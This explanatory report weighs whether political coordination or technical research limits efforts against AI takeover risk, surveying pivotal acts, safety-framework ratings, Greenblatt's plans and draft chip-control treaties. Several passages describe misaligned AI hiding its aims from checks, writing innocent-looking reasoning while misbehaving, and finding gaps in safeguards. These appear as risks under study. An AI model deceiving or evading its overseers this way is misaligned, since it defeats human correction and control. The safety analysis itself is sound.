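# Is coordination, rather than technical invention, the bottleneck to ending AI risk?

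## What does it mean to say that coordination is the bottleneck?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will kill a large part of humanity or permanently take control of the future away from humans. Researchers have proposed many measures against it, from incident reporting by AI companies to an international agreement that slows development. The coordination thesis is the claim that people already know these measures in outline, and that the limiting factor is agreement and enforcement. "Coordination" here means that several actors each hold back or contribute because they have agreed to do so and expect the others to do the same.

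*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) states the thesis bluntly. Its author, who heads the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, argues that companies are not applying existing best practices and that a serious regulatory regime, even a national one, "would probably cut most of the risk". CeSIA does the kind of advocacy the essay recommends, and the author tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

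Most people who first hear the claim that coordination is the bottleneck find it either obvious or absurd, depending on which risk and which measures they have in mind. The claim is also a response to an older argument that the outcome depends on a technical feat and hardly at all on agreement.

### Why one careless developer is enough

The older argument starts from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Developers train a modern system on data and feedback rather than writing out its aims, and they have no dependable way to look inside afterwards and see what aims the training produced. In a weak system, a wrong aim does limited harm and people can correct it. In a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, a wrong aim could do far more harm, and people might be unable to correct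 it. Even the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to the most pessimistic version of the argument, sees very little chance that humanity would keep meaningful control once very powerful misaligned systems were running.

The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could build an AI that causes an irreversible catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. This period does not end just because the leading developer is cautious. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms.

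If safety depends on every developer separately choosing restraint, the risk grows with the number of developers. Suppose ten developers could each build a fatal system, and each has an independent 95% chance of refraining. The chance that all ten refrain is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. With thirty developers, it is about 21%. These figures are invented, and real developers watch one another instead of deciding independently, but the example shows why a safe product from one careful company would not remove the risk from the others.

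A pivotal act is an action that ends the acute risk period. Writers usually imagine someone using powerful AI to carry it out. Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying all the GPUs, the chips developers use to train and run AI. He says he does not advocate this, and offers it as a rough gauge of how much power a pivotal act would take.

### "We could go do that thing right now"

In point 7 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI weak enough to be safe could not perform such an act. Stopping everyone else from building dangerous AI takes a great deal of power, and an AI with that much power would no longer be safe because of its weakness. If humans could perform the act themselves, nobody would need to wait for AI. He had made the same point to the AI researcher Richard Ngo in a September 2021 conversation: "if it didn't require superintelligence, we could go do that thing right now". He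 added that, as far as he could tell, humans could not perform any act of that kind.

What "we" can do about AI risk depends on who "we" refers to. Humanity as a whole could stop making advanced AI chips this month without inventing anything, because manufacturers would only have to switch off their machines. No AI laboratory can bring that about, and a government can do so only as far as its power reaches. So the fact that nobody has performed a sufficient act does not show that the act needs a superintelligence. People can understand a measure and have the means to carry it out, yet leave it undone because the parties do not agree. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives the small example of DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check the orders for dangerous sequences. Specialists have long urged it and the American AI Action Plan mentions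 it, but it was still not mandatory in July 2026.

Yudkowsky does consider coordination. In point 7, he argues that people cannot solve the problem today because other actors, roughly as strong as they are, do not want it solved, which amounts to a coordination failure. The CeSIA essay proposes winning those actors over, whereas Yudkowsky looks for enough power to override them. He also argues, in point 4, that joint restraint by the powerful only postpones the danger unless progress in both computer hardware and software stops worldwide.

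Someone also asked him directly in September 2021 whether his gloom came from technical or social difficulties. He said it came from technical ones, because a handful of major governments could not keep others from building the fatal system unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. The questioner objected that this sounded like a coordination problem on the scale of all humanity. He replied that "relative to remotely plausible levels of future coordination, we have a technical problem".

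This seems to be the crux, and it is a political forecast. The claim that only a superintelligence would be enough depends on the belief that governments will never agree on sufficient measures, which nobody can establish by studying algorithms. Christiano makes a different forecast from much the same facts. He grants that getting everyone not to build powerful AI requires a kind of geopolitical coordination that has often failed, and that success would be historically unusual. He still gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives to humanity surviving by any route.

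Point 30 of *AGI Ruin* argues against a seemingly obvious workaround, plan evaluation, in which a powerful AI proposes a plan and people judge whether it is sound before acting on it. Yudkowsky argues that a pivotal act people cannot perform today must draw on something the AI has worked out and they have not, so they lack the knowledge to trace all the plan's effects. If they could trace them all, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that domain. He concludes that no AI output is both pivotal and "humanly checkable".

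Christiano calls this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", arguing that in virtually every field of research and development, verifying a solution is far easier than coming up with one. His evidence is good for ordinary engineering, where a bad design tends to fail a test. It is weaker for the case that worries Yudkowsky, where the plan's author is at least as clever as the checkers and is trying to fool them.

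But point 30 also rests on an assumption from point 7, that the AI's help must be something people could not have thought of. If agreement is missing, the AI might help by drafting a treaty or an inspection scheme that negotiators could have come up with but didn't, and that they can read clause by clause. Even then, they may still have to trust the AI that wrote it.

### Many institutions instead of one

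An early alternative to the pivotal act came from another AI researcher, Andrew Critch. In April 2022 Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, took apart an argument he had heard from dozens of people. It runs:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with human-level ability across the board, could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe one.
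3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts the first premise, and the second if "the group lets" is changed to "the world lets". He rejects the conclusion because a group with an AGI need not do everything itself. Well before it has an AGI, the group will probably have developed other surprising capabilities. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted them, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation. He adds that even having a plan to shut rivals down by force does harm. Rivals who learn of the plan will race harder and take more risks, and the laboratory will have to hire people who are comfortable with sabotage.

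Two months later, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) named the alternative a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each do part of the work of reaching a pivotal outcome. A pivotal outcome is a change in the world large enough to put humanity on a safe path. Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters physically disables any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed and built the emitters and installed them in their own jurisdictions. Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no single actor has a weak act available that would be enough, and takes this as a reason to stop looking for a single actor.

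Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the example sounded gentle only because it was vague. It left open who would control the emitters and what would happen to a country that refused to let anyone monitor its computers. These are fair questions, and Critch has no worked-out answer to them. He concedes that a distributed process involves solving "a ton of coordination problems" and does not predict that humanity will solve them. A commenter on the April post objected that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Other defenders of pivotal acts pointed out that a slow process may be less likely to cause a disaster itself but still give somebody else more time to cause one.

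I think most readers would agree Critch showed that "it takes more than any one actor can safely do" and "it takes a superintelligence" are separate claims.

### Putting numbers on "bottleneck"

In this report a bottleneck is the factor whose improvement would, at the margin, do most to raise the chance of success. A toy model makes that definite. Let T be the chance that adequate means of ending the acute risk period exist, and let C be the chance that the relevant parties agree on those means and apply them, given that they exist. Then

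success = T × C.

Take T = 0.8 and C = 0.1. Both values are illustrations and nobody has measured either.

| | T | C | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Better means | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Better agreement | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| An invention makes cheating visible | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |

Raising T by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the chance of success, while raising C by 0.1 adds 0.08, eight times as much. The gain from raising either factor is proportional to the other factor, so the smaller one is always the bottleneck. Somebody who shares Yudkowsky's view of the technical problem might put T at 0.02 and leave C at 0.1. On those estimates the coordination thesis is false, because raising T by 0.1 adds 0.01 and raising C by 0.1 adds only 0.002.

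The last row of the table deserves a closer look, because it spoils the neat contrast between technical and political work. Political will is the readiness of those who set and enforce policy to bear the costs of acting on a risk, and it is only one ingredient of C. Two governments may both be willing to slow down, and both hold off because each expects the other to cheat. What they lack is treaty verification, the means by which parties to an agreement find out whether the others are keeping it. An engineer who builds a device that reveals secret training runs has done technical work, and in the model the whole benefit arrives through C. (The jump to 0.3 is again made up.)

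Coordination also raises T, because an agreement to slow down gives researchers more time. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has tried to estimate the combined effect. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that he put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% with roughly today's level of effort and about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement with a slowdown. He has since lowered his estimate of the reduction. These are one researcher's tentative guesses, but they are closer than the toy model to what people in the field dispute.

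Whether to work on C also depends on how hard it is to raise. With the starting values above, work on C is the better use of effort only if raising C by a point takes less than eight times as much effort as raising T by a point, and whatever keeps C low may also make it hard to raise. The London policy institute Chatham House describes cooperation on AI as "near impossible" and expects durable governance to emerge, if at all, in response to a crisis. If that is right, C might be the bottleneck and working on it might still be a poor use of effort.

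Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that coordination is so hard. She asks what would prevent four heads of AI companies who themselves speak of a huge risk from agreeing on a mutual pause and bringing in the others they need, including China's leader. Her short post consists mostly of such questions, so it does more to shift the burden of proof than to show that a pause would be easy. Mengesha (2026), in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, gives a reason to suspect that coordination is also neglected, though he writes about a narrower kind, the capacity of institutions to respond together once prevention has failed. He argues that institutions systematically underinvest in this capacity because the benefits are diffuse and the costs concentrated. Where that happens, some easy improvements probably remain.

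The other caution is that T and C belong to a particular plan, so T from one plan can't be combined with C from another. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* described technical and political ability as partial substitutes, since someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political ability, and someone who ruled the world would need no technical ability. A pivotal act by one laboratory needs little agreement but an enormous technical success, say C = 0.9 and T = 0.05, which gives 0.045. An international halt might have the values in the table's first row, which give 0.08. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and his critics is about which of these products is larger.

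### Three claims under one name

"We already know what to do" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others:

- People know how to stop the development of more dangerous AI.
- People know how to make present AI systems much safer.
- People know how to make a superintelligence safe.

The claim about stopping depends least on scientific progress, because a halt requires no theory of how to shape a machine's aims. It does require that somebody can find and control enough of the compute (specialised chips and the calculations they perform) that developers use to train and run AI. Even Yudkowsky has imagined a halt, in fiction about a world that shut down all progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only in one hidden base. His objection is that "Earth was never going to go down that route", which is a judgement about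 C.

The CeSIA essay mostly defends the claim about present systems. It quotes Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, who says he once expected that solving misalignment would take very deep insights and now sees something more like "a list of 40 things" that don't seem that hard but that companies lack the time or appetite to do. If he is right, coordination is the bottleneck for making today's AI safer, though T is high here partly because that goal is modest. A company that did all forty would not have ended the acute risk period, since another could still build something far more capable to which the list no longer applied.

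Hardly anyone in this debate claims that coordination is the bottleneck to building superintelligence safely. The head of CeSIA concedes in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that "we don't know robustly how to align a superintelligence". In 2022, Christiano wrote that no existing plan for aligning AI had a particularly high probability of working without a lot of iteration. Invention is therefore still a bottleneck for anyone who wants to build superintelligence soon and survive it, and quite possibly a tighter one than coordination.

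One can consistently accept the claims about stopping and about present systems while denying the one about superintelligence. This is roughly the CeSIA position, which puts political will first because it gives researchers time to try to solve the harder problem. On that view, the bottleneck would move if governments agreed on a halt and kept to it. C would no longer be the small number, and whether the halt could ever safely end would depend on research that nobody has yet done.

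## Are the solutions to AI risk already known in outline?

The head of CeSIA's main argument for political will is that AI companies have known about some safety measures for years and still do not apply them. Few companies routinely report incidents, and they have publicly confirmed little about the methods behind their models' apparent good behavior. He adds that companies also make mistakes on issues that safety researchers already understand.

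Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Reading this chain of thought is one of the better ways to catch a model planning something its developer would not want, but only if the developer does not reward chains of thought for looking good. A model trained with such rewards can learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. Anthropic has acknowledged that it accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought more than once. Preventing this would have required better internal checks but no new science.

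He also mentions the constitutional classifier, a filter that checks users' questions and the model's answers against a written set of rules. He considers it one of the most effective protections against misuse. More than a year after the method was published, nobody had released a ready-to-use version, so each company's safety team may have to rebuild it. At smaller companies, that team is often a handful of people.

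Buck Shlegeris applies the same thought to misalignment in his remark about a list of 40 things. Over five years he has become more hopeful about the problem and far less hopeful about the companies. His remark is informal and does not itemise the 40 things. The other evidence in the CeSIA essay, a set of ratings by the French non-profit SaferAI, does include an itemised list.

### What SaferAI's ratings measure

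SaferAI rates frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. The CeSIA essay cites ratings of 35% for Anthropic, the best company, and 59% for an imaginary company that adopted every best practice found in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account with slightly different figures, scoring twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), 0% means that a framework does not mention a criterion and 100% means that its treatment is exemplary.

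Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came bottom with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The criteria fall into four groups:

| Kind of measure | Examples | Median company | Best practice of any company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | An executive in charge of risk, internal audit, board oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | Security against theft of the model, filters against misuse, monitoring | 21% | 54% |
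| Risk identification | Open-ended searches for unknown dangers, models of how harm could come about | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A stated maximum risk, measurable danger thresholds | 17% | 39% |

The governance row is good evidence for the CeSIA position. Internal audit already exists, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on it, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. The bottom row supports the position less. Even a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score only 39% on risk analysis, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary practices may still be under development.

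So the gap between 18% and 54% is a fair estimate of how much companies could improve by copying one another, without inventing anything. The gap between 54% and 100% is harder to interpret because it includes both missing science and ordinary practices from other industries that no AI company has adopted yet, and the scores do not separate the two.

These percentages are scores against particular lists of practices, not shares of the risk. In the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, Anthropic scored 82% against a list of best practices from the British government. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used companies' disclosures about their behaviour to score 16 of them on eight voluntary commitments to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, against an average of 53%. A company's score depends heavily on how demanding the list is, and also on what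 the company thinks its framework is for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Cohere's framework emphasises risks in particular domains instead of concentrating on catastrophic ones, which may explain part of its 8%.

SaferAI's method is also limited, as its researchers acknowledge, because it scores what a company has written down, and mostly whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is. A company could raise its score considerably by hiring a good policy writer. The CeSIA essay claims that a serious national regime would probably cut most of the risk, but supporting that claim requires evidence of how much such measures reduce risk, and none of these ratings provides it.

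Stronger evidence that ignorance is not the obstacle comes from measures that companies adopted and then dropped. Several had promised to pause development if their systems crossed specified danger thresholds. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated such promises, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The top grade in that index was a C+. These companies already knew about the measure, though they could argue that their commitments were badly designed. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders often can't tell a sensible revision from a retreat, because companies do not publish their reasons for each change.

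The same index gives slight reason to doubt that law will close the gap quickly. The European Union leads in AI safety regulation, but its top AI company, Mistral, came last. That isn't a fair test yet, because the index came out in July 2026, a month before enforcement of the EU's code of practice for such companies was due to start.

### Where the list gives out

Stelling and colleagues found the frameworks "vastly underdeveloped" in their measures against loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. The frameworks typically described open research directions instead of such measures. This part of the frameworks matters most for superintelligence, and the ways a developer can argue that a system is safe help explain why it is so thin.

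A developer can argue that an AI system lacks the ability to do serious harm, that the safeguards around it would prevent harm even if the system tried to cause it, or that the system is unlikely to try. Researchers call these inability, control and alignment arguments.

The inability argument cannot apply to a superintelligence, by definition. The control argument weakens as the system gets better at finding gaps in its safeguards, and past some point the system will find them better than the people who built the safeguards. Only the alignment argument then remains, and it requires knowing the system's goals, which developers have no dependable way to determine. Most measures on SaferAI's list support the inability and control arguments, so a company can follow the list conscientiously and still, as its systems improve, end up with no argument that they are safe.

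Some claims that a solution exists in outline have obscured the need for research to find part of it. An earlier post, *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, described "a pretty solid playbook of helpful interventions" in four categories: alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful but careful AI projects, and information security. People can act on the last three, but alignment research is supposed to produce the solution, so including it in a plan does not mean the solution is known in outline. The post claimed only that these interventions raise the odds of success and were enough of a plan for the time being. The claim about the odds still looks reasonable.

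### Greenblatt's plans

None of the ratings estimates the risk itself. Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate it in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), which sorts possible futures by how much political will exists and how much time that will gives for safety work before developers build systems they might not be able to control.

| Plan | Who makes the effort | Time for safety work |
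|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, by securing a lead over rivals | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading company, by spending its own lead on safety | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute | Almost none |

In Plans C and D, the team is working towards a handoff, when people pass the remaining safety research to AI systems they believe are safe enough. Greenblatt expects the handoff to be rushed. The CeSIA essay describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place.

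Greenblatt estimated takeover risk at 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, a relative reduction of 84%. The head of CeSIA attributes most of that reduction to political will. In 2026, Greenblatt raised the Plan A estimate to about 19%. Measured against the same 45%, the reduction is then 58%. According to the CeSIA essay, the 84% reduction requires a nearly ideal version of Plan A.

Cutting the chance of losing control of the future by 58% would be an enormous achievement, and on these numbers no other option for a world in Plan D would reduce it nearly as much. But the remaining 19% chance is slightly worse than the chance of dying in one turn of Russian roulette. One safety researcher presented a plan that left a 10 to 20% chance of takeover, and later admitted to having lost sight of how terrible that range is.

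Under Plan A the governments have already agreed, so C is close to 1 in the previous section's toy model, but a 19% risk remains. Some of that risk presumably comes from the agreement breaking down or somebody cheating. The rest is the chance that ten years of well-supported work do not produce an AI that is safe to build. When Greenblatt raised his estimate from 7% to 19%, he was in effect saying that agreement would leave more risk than he had thought.

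The figures for the other plans support the coordination thesis less strongly than the CeSIA essay implies. Greenblatt thinks an agreement would help a great deal, but he doesn't treat it as necessary for survival. He gives humanity a 55% chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D, which involves no agreement. He put the risk at 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Moving from E to D therefore removes 30 percentage points of risk and requires something like ten committed people in each company. Moving from D to the revised Plan A removes 26 points and requires an international agreement. The comparison is rough because the 75% dates from 2025 and the 19% for Plan A from 2026. This may partly explain why Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into advancing Plans C and D through the staff and leaders of AI companies, while the head of CeSIA wants it to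 go into persuading policymakers.

### What the bought time is for

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, turned Plan A into a detailed story called *AI 2040*, with Greenblatt as a co-author. In the story, the United States and China strike a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Ordinary AI keeps improving during the delay, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans are in paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The authors call their proposal "the least bad plan we currently know of" and stress that it is a recommendation and not a prediction.

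According to that summary, the decade is spent solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. A delay with no progress on alignment would leave developers in 2040 with much the same problem they would have had in 2030. Some of Plan A's benefit comes from giving companies that are not racing time to apply the measures they already know, and some depends on researchers using the time to make new discoveries. Greenblatt's two figures do not separate these benefits, so the full 26 points cannot count as evidence that the solutions are already known.

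They are also one person's judgements. Greenblatt was the second most accurate forecaster of AI progress in 2025, out of 413 entries, as Zvi notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But forecasters find out within a year whether they were right about AI capabilities, while nobody has been able to score an estimate of takeover risk. An estimate that nearly triples within a year is too unstable to be a measurement, and he does not present it as one.

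Some readers of the scenario thought ten years was far too short. Under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter suggested that people might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. The project had included a longer halt, Plan S, as an alternative, and one of the scenario's co-authors replied that it was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". If the people who wrote the most detailed plan available are unsure whether they should have asked for a much longer delay, the outline is still missing a major part.

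### Do developers have a plan for superintelligence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the "no" case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people know how to stop the development of superintelligence but not how to align it, so they accept the coordination thesis only as it applies to stopping. Yudkowsky's position has changed considerably since 2021, when he insisted that the problem was technical for all practical purposes, though his opinion of alignment research has not improved.

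AI companies have safety plans, and *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* calls the one Google published in April 2025 the best. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2025), who wrote it for Google DeepMind, distinguish misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and focus on technical approaches to the first two. The paper that praised the plan also objects that it depends on at least eight conditions and fails if any one of them is not met.

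If a plan needs eight independent conditions to hold and each has a 90% chance, the chance that all eight hold is 43%. At 80% each, it is 17%. Backups improve the odds. A step that can succeed by any of three independent routes, each with a 50% chance, succeeds 87.5% of the time. The critic grants that Google's plan contains some alternatives of this kind but wants many more. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the conditions are surely not independent, so the calculation is only a reason not to assume that a plan is plausible because each of its steps is.

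Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* assumes that developers may not solve alignment in time. Under its plan, developers train a model, use many separate checks to look for warning signs of misalignment, and go back to change the training if they find any. The hypothesis is that the warning signs will probably stop after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model that has reached that point is very likely aligned. Anthropic says it is not certain of this.

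The plan depends mostly on its second part. A model might show no warning signs because its aims are right, or because it has learned to hide them. Each round of training against visible signs favours both kinds of model. Varied and independent checks make it harder for a badly aligned model to pass all of them. That may well be enough for the early human-level systems that the plan covers, but a superintelligence would be better at passing checks than anyone is at designing them.

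Others in the field have complained that the plans are too sketchy to assess. *What's the short timeline plan?*, by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, expressed concern about how few detailed plans were public. The head of CeSIA, who posts as Charbel-Raphael, has a similar complaint about "safe by design" research, which tries to build systems whose safety follows from their construction. Two years after one such plan appeared, he was still asking for a prototype that could safely play something like Super Mario. He said the lack of prototypes was his main reason for not recommending more of this research to policymakers. So although he argues that "we already know enough", he applies quite a strict test to ideas for the harder problem, and they have not passed it.

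### What fixing known failures would prove

In Greenblatt's Plans C and D, AI systems eventually take over the safety research. If a company gave such systems ten known alignment failures and they fixed them all, that would support the claim about present systems, because companies would find it harder to say they lack the time for Shlegeris's list.

Success on ten known problems would not settle whether the same methods would work on a superintelligence, mainly because people would have chosen the problems. They would already know that each one existed and could check whether the fix had worked. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a failure that nobody has found, in a system that benefits from keeping it hidden, and success on known problems is weak evidence about that. A mitigation may also reduce a bad behaviour without removing its cause, and that difference matters more as the system becomes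 more capable.

A developer can also be willing to act but lack the means. For example, a company might test a profitable new model, find that it does not reliably follow its instructions, and hold it back even though no agreement requires it to. The company has used a well-known measure, testing, but if it cannot then fix the model, it lacks a technique for doing so.

### Would a solution to alignment be enough?

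Some researchers think the debate about alignment gives the technical problem too much importance. In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, AI researcher David Krueger asked the audience to imagine that everybody woke up tomorrow a thousand times smarter. Many people would start exploiting flaws in laws and institutions that nobody is clever enough to exploit now. Even if alignment worked, AI that faithfully served each of its users would have a similar effect, which he compares to anarchy, while AI that faithfully served only its developer would concentrate power in that developer's hands.

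Krueger also argues that partial success at alignment can make things worse, which he calls the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it doesn't do what its owner asks. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful and profitable well before it becomes trustworthy, so companies have a strong incentive to release it before it is safe to trust. His example is a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The owner would collect all of the money but bear only a tiny share of the risk. If a million such decisions were made independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

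Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, compares AI with nuclear technology. Engineers have more or less solved the problem of making nuclear devices reliably do what their operators want, whether that is generating electricity or destroying cities. The remaining danger of nuclear war is institutional. In Casper's view, alignment is sufficient for safety only if interactions among many systems cause no catastrophe and the people who control AI are dependably benevolent and responsible. He thinks it more likely than not that alignment techniques are already good enough. This makes him one of the few people who would answer "yes" to the question even for the hardest case, though he expects harm to come mostly from people who ignore good practice.

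A commenter on Casper's essay replied that avoiding extinction requires either never building superintelligence or having both adequate safety practices and a way to ensure everyone follows them. Better containment is still worth inventing even if some laboratories study dangerous viruses with too few precautions. This seems right, and it limits what the institutional argument can prove. Krueger and Casper give good reasons to think a technical solution would not be sufficient, but much weaker reasons to think it is unnecessary.

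Those on the other side hope that a good enough technical solution would remove most of the coordination problem. A developer who loses control of a superintelligence dies with everyone else, so developers might adopt a safe method without a treaty if it added little burden. Krueger doubts that the burden would ever be so small, because much of it lies in knowing that a system is safe. Even with the same alignment method, a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions will be slower than one that doesn't, because people may take weeks to discuss a result that an AI could act on in milliseconds.

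### How far the claim holds

The claim that the measures are known in outline is mostly right for present AI systems. AI companies have yet to adopt many measures that other companies or industries already use, and they have gone back on some they had adopted, such as the pause promises. Governance and transparency need hardly any new ideas. Protection against loss of control needs more, since Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks mostly gave open research directions where they should have described safeguards. The further claim that the known measures would remove "most of the risk" is a guess.

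On present evidence, the claim is wrong for superintelligence. The existing outlines are research programmes or bets that the warning signs will be visible in time. Casper's contrary view depends on future systems responding to today's techniques roughly as today's systems do, which nobody has been able to test. The lack of a solution is not evidence that the problem is insoluble. Greenblatt's 19% implies that he expects a well-used decade to be enough in most cases.

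The claim that we know in outline how to stop AI development holds in principle, because a halt requires control over chips but no theory of AI systems' goals. Maintaining a halt for ten or twenty-five years is harder, because better algorithms let people do more with fewer chips, so the claim is less secure over time. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that Plan A does too little about this, and another replied that it includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. Even supporters of a halt say it requires technical, legal and institutional systems that still have to be built.

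## Could people understand and enforce the agreements now proposed?

Two groups have written, step by step, the agreement they would like governments to make. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would stop progress towards superintelligence, while the AI Futures Project's Plan A would slow it. MIRI's team acknowledges using language models for background research and some drafting, but humans wrote the vast majority of the treaty's text. So the draft is not the kind of plan Yudkowsky warned about, in which the author is cleverer than the people checking it.

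Both proposals work by controlling chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, gives two of the main reasons for this approach. Training a leading model takes a huge amount of compute, an amount that has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The sites that house this compute are also large physical objects, so they are easier for outsiders to monitor than data or algorithms.

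### A treaty that stops training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, and counts chips in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip.

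| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

The ban is strict enough that nobody could legally train a new model on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train, though people could keep using existing models.

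The chip limit and the training limits complement each other. According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, 27 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days would perform about 3×10²⁹ FLOP. That is about 10²⁰ FLOP per chip per day. At that rate, sixteen chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would pass the monitoring threshold in under a week but would take about a year and a half to reach the banned level. Anyone who wanted to reach it sooner would have to hide more chips.

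To enforce such an agreement, intelligence agencies and police would first locate existing chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. Governments would then track new chips from the factory, and inspectors in the monitored facilities would check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. The inspectors would need continuing physical access at first, but tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later do some of their work.

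The coalition also bans research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade the checks. Inspectors interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and confirm that permitted training runs use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Research is still the hardest part to check because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, and a researcher can have one anywhere. The small number of skilled people also helps less once AI systems can do much of the research themselves. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

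If a country builds dangerous AI anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions. After that, Scher and colleagues mention only "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. They want nearly every country to join because a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and someone else might catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China did.

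They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warn that advances in AI could make it less effective. The restrictions would last until the dangers had passed, perhaps for decades. One possible condition for lifting them is a multi-year track record of researchers solving alignment problems.

### Plan A, and its stricter alternative

Plan A permits progress, so its rules have to do more. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes in detail the 90-page scenario, in which the United States proposes the deal in 2029.

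1. Large owners of chips declare what they have, starting with companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Within a year, every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute has accounted for its share.
2. All new training stops while each country inspects the other's infrastructure and fits its data centres with devices to verify the pause. Existing models keep running.
3. The two governments take joint control of new chips. Few companies design them and few factories make them, so auditors from both sides can check that they go only to licensed customers.
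4. The chips go into secure data centres that both sides can inspect.
5. Training restarts in 2030 under a ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount.
6. In 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, developers stop making it more capable and concentrate on alignment. They resume a careful advance towards superintelligence in 2040.

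The companies must publish nearly everything about how they train AI, but customers' conversations with it stay private. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the aim in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) as an agreement that works even if each side expects the other to cheat as much as it can.

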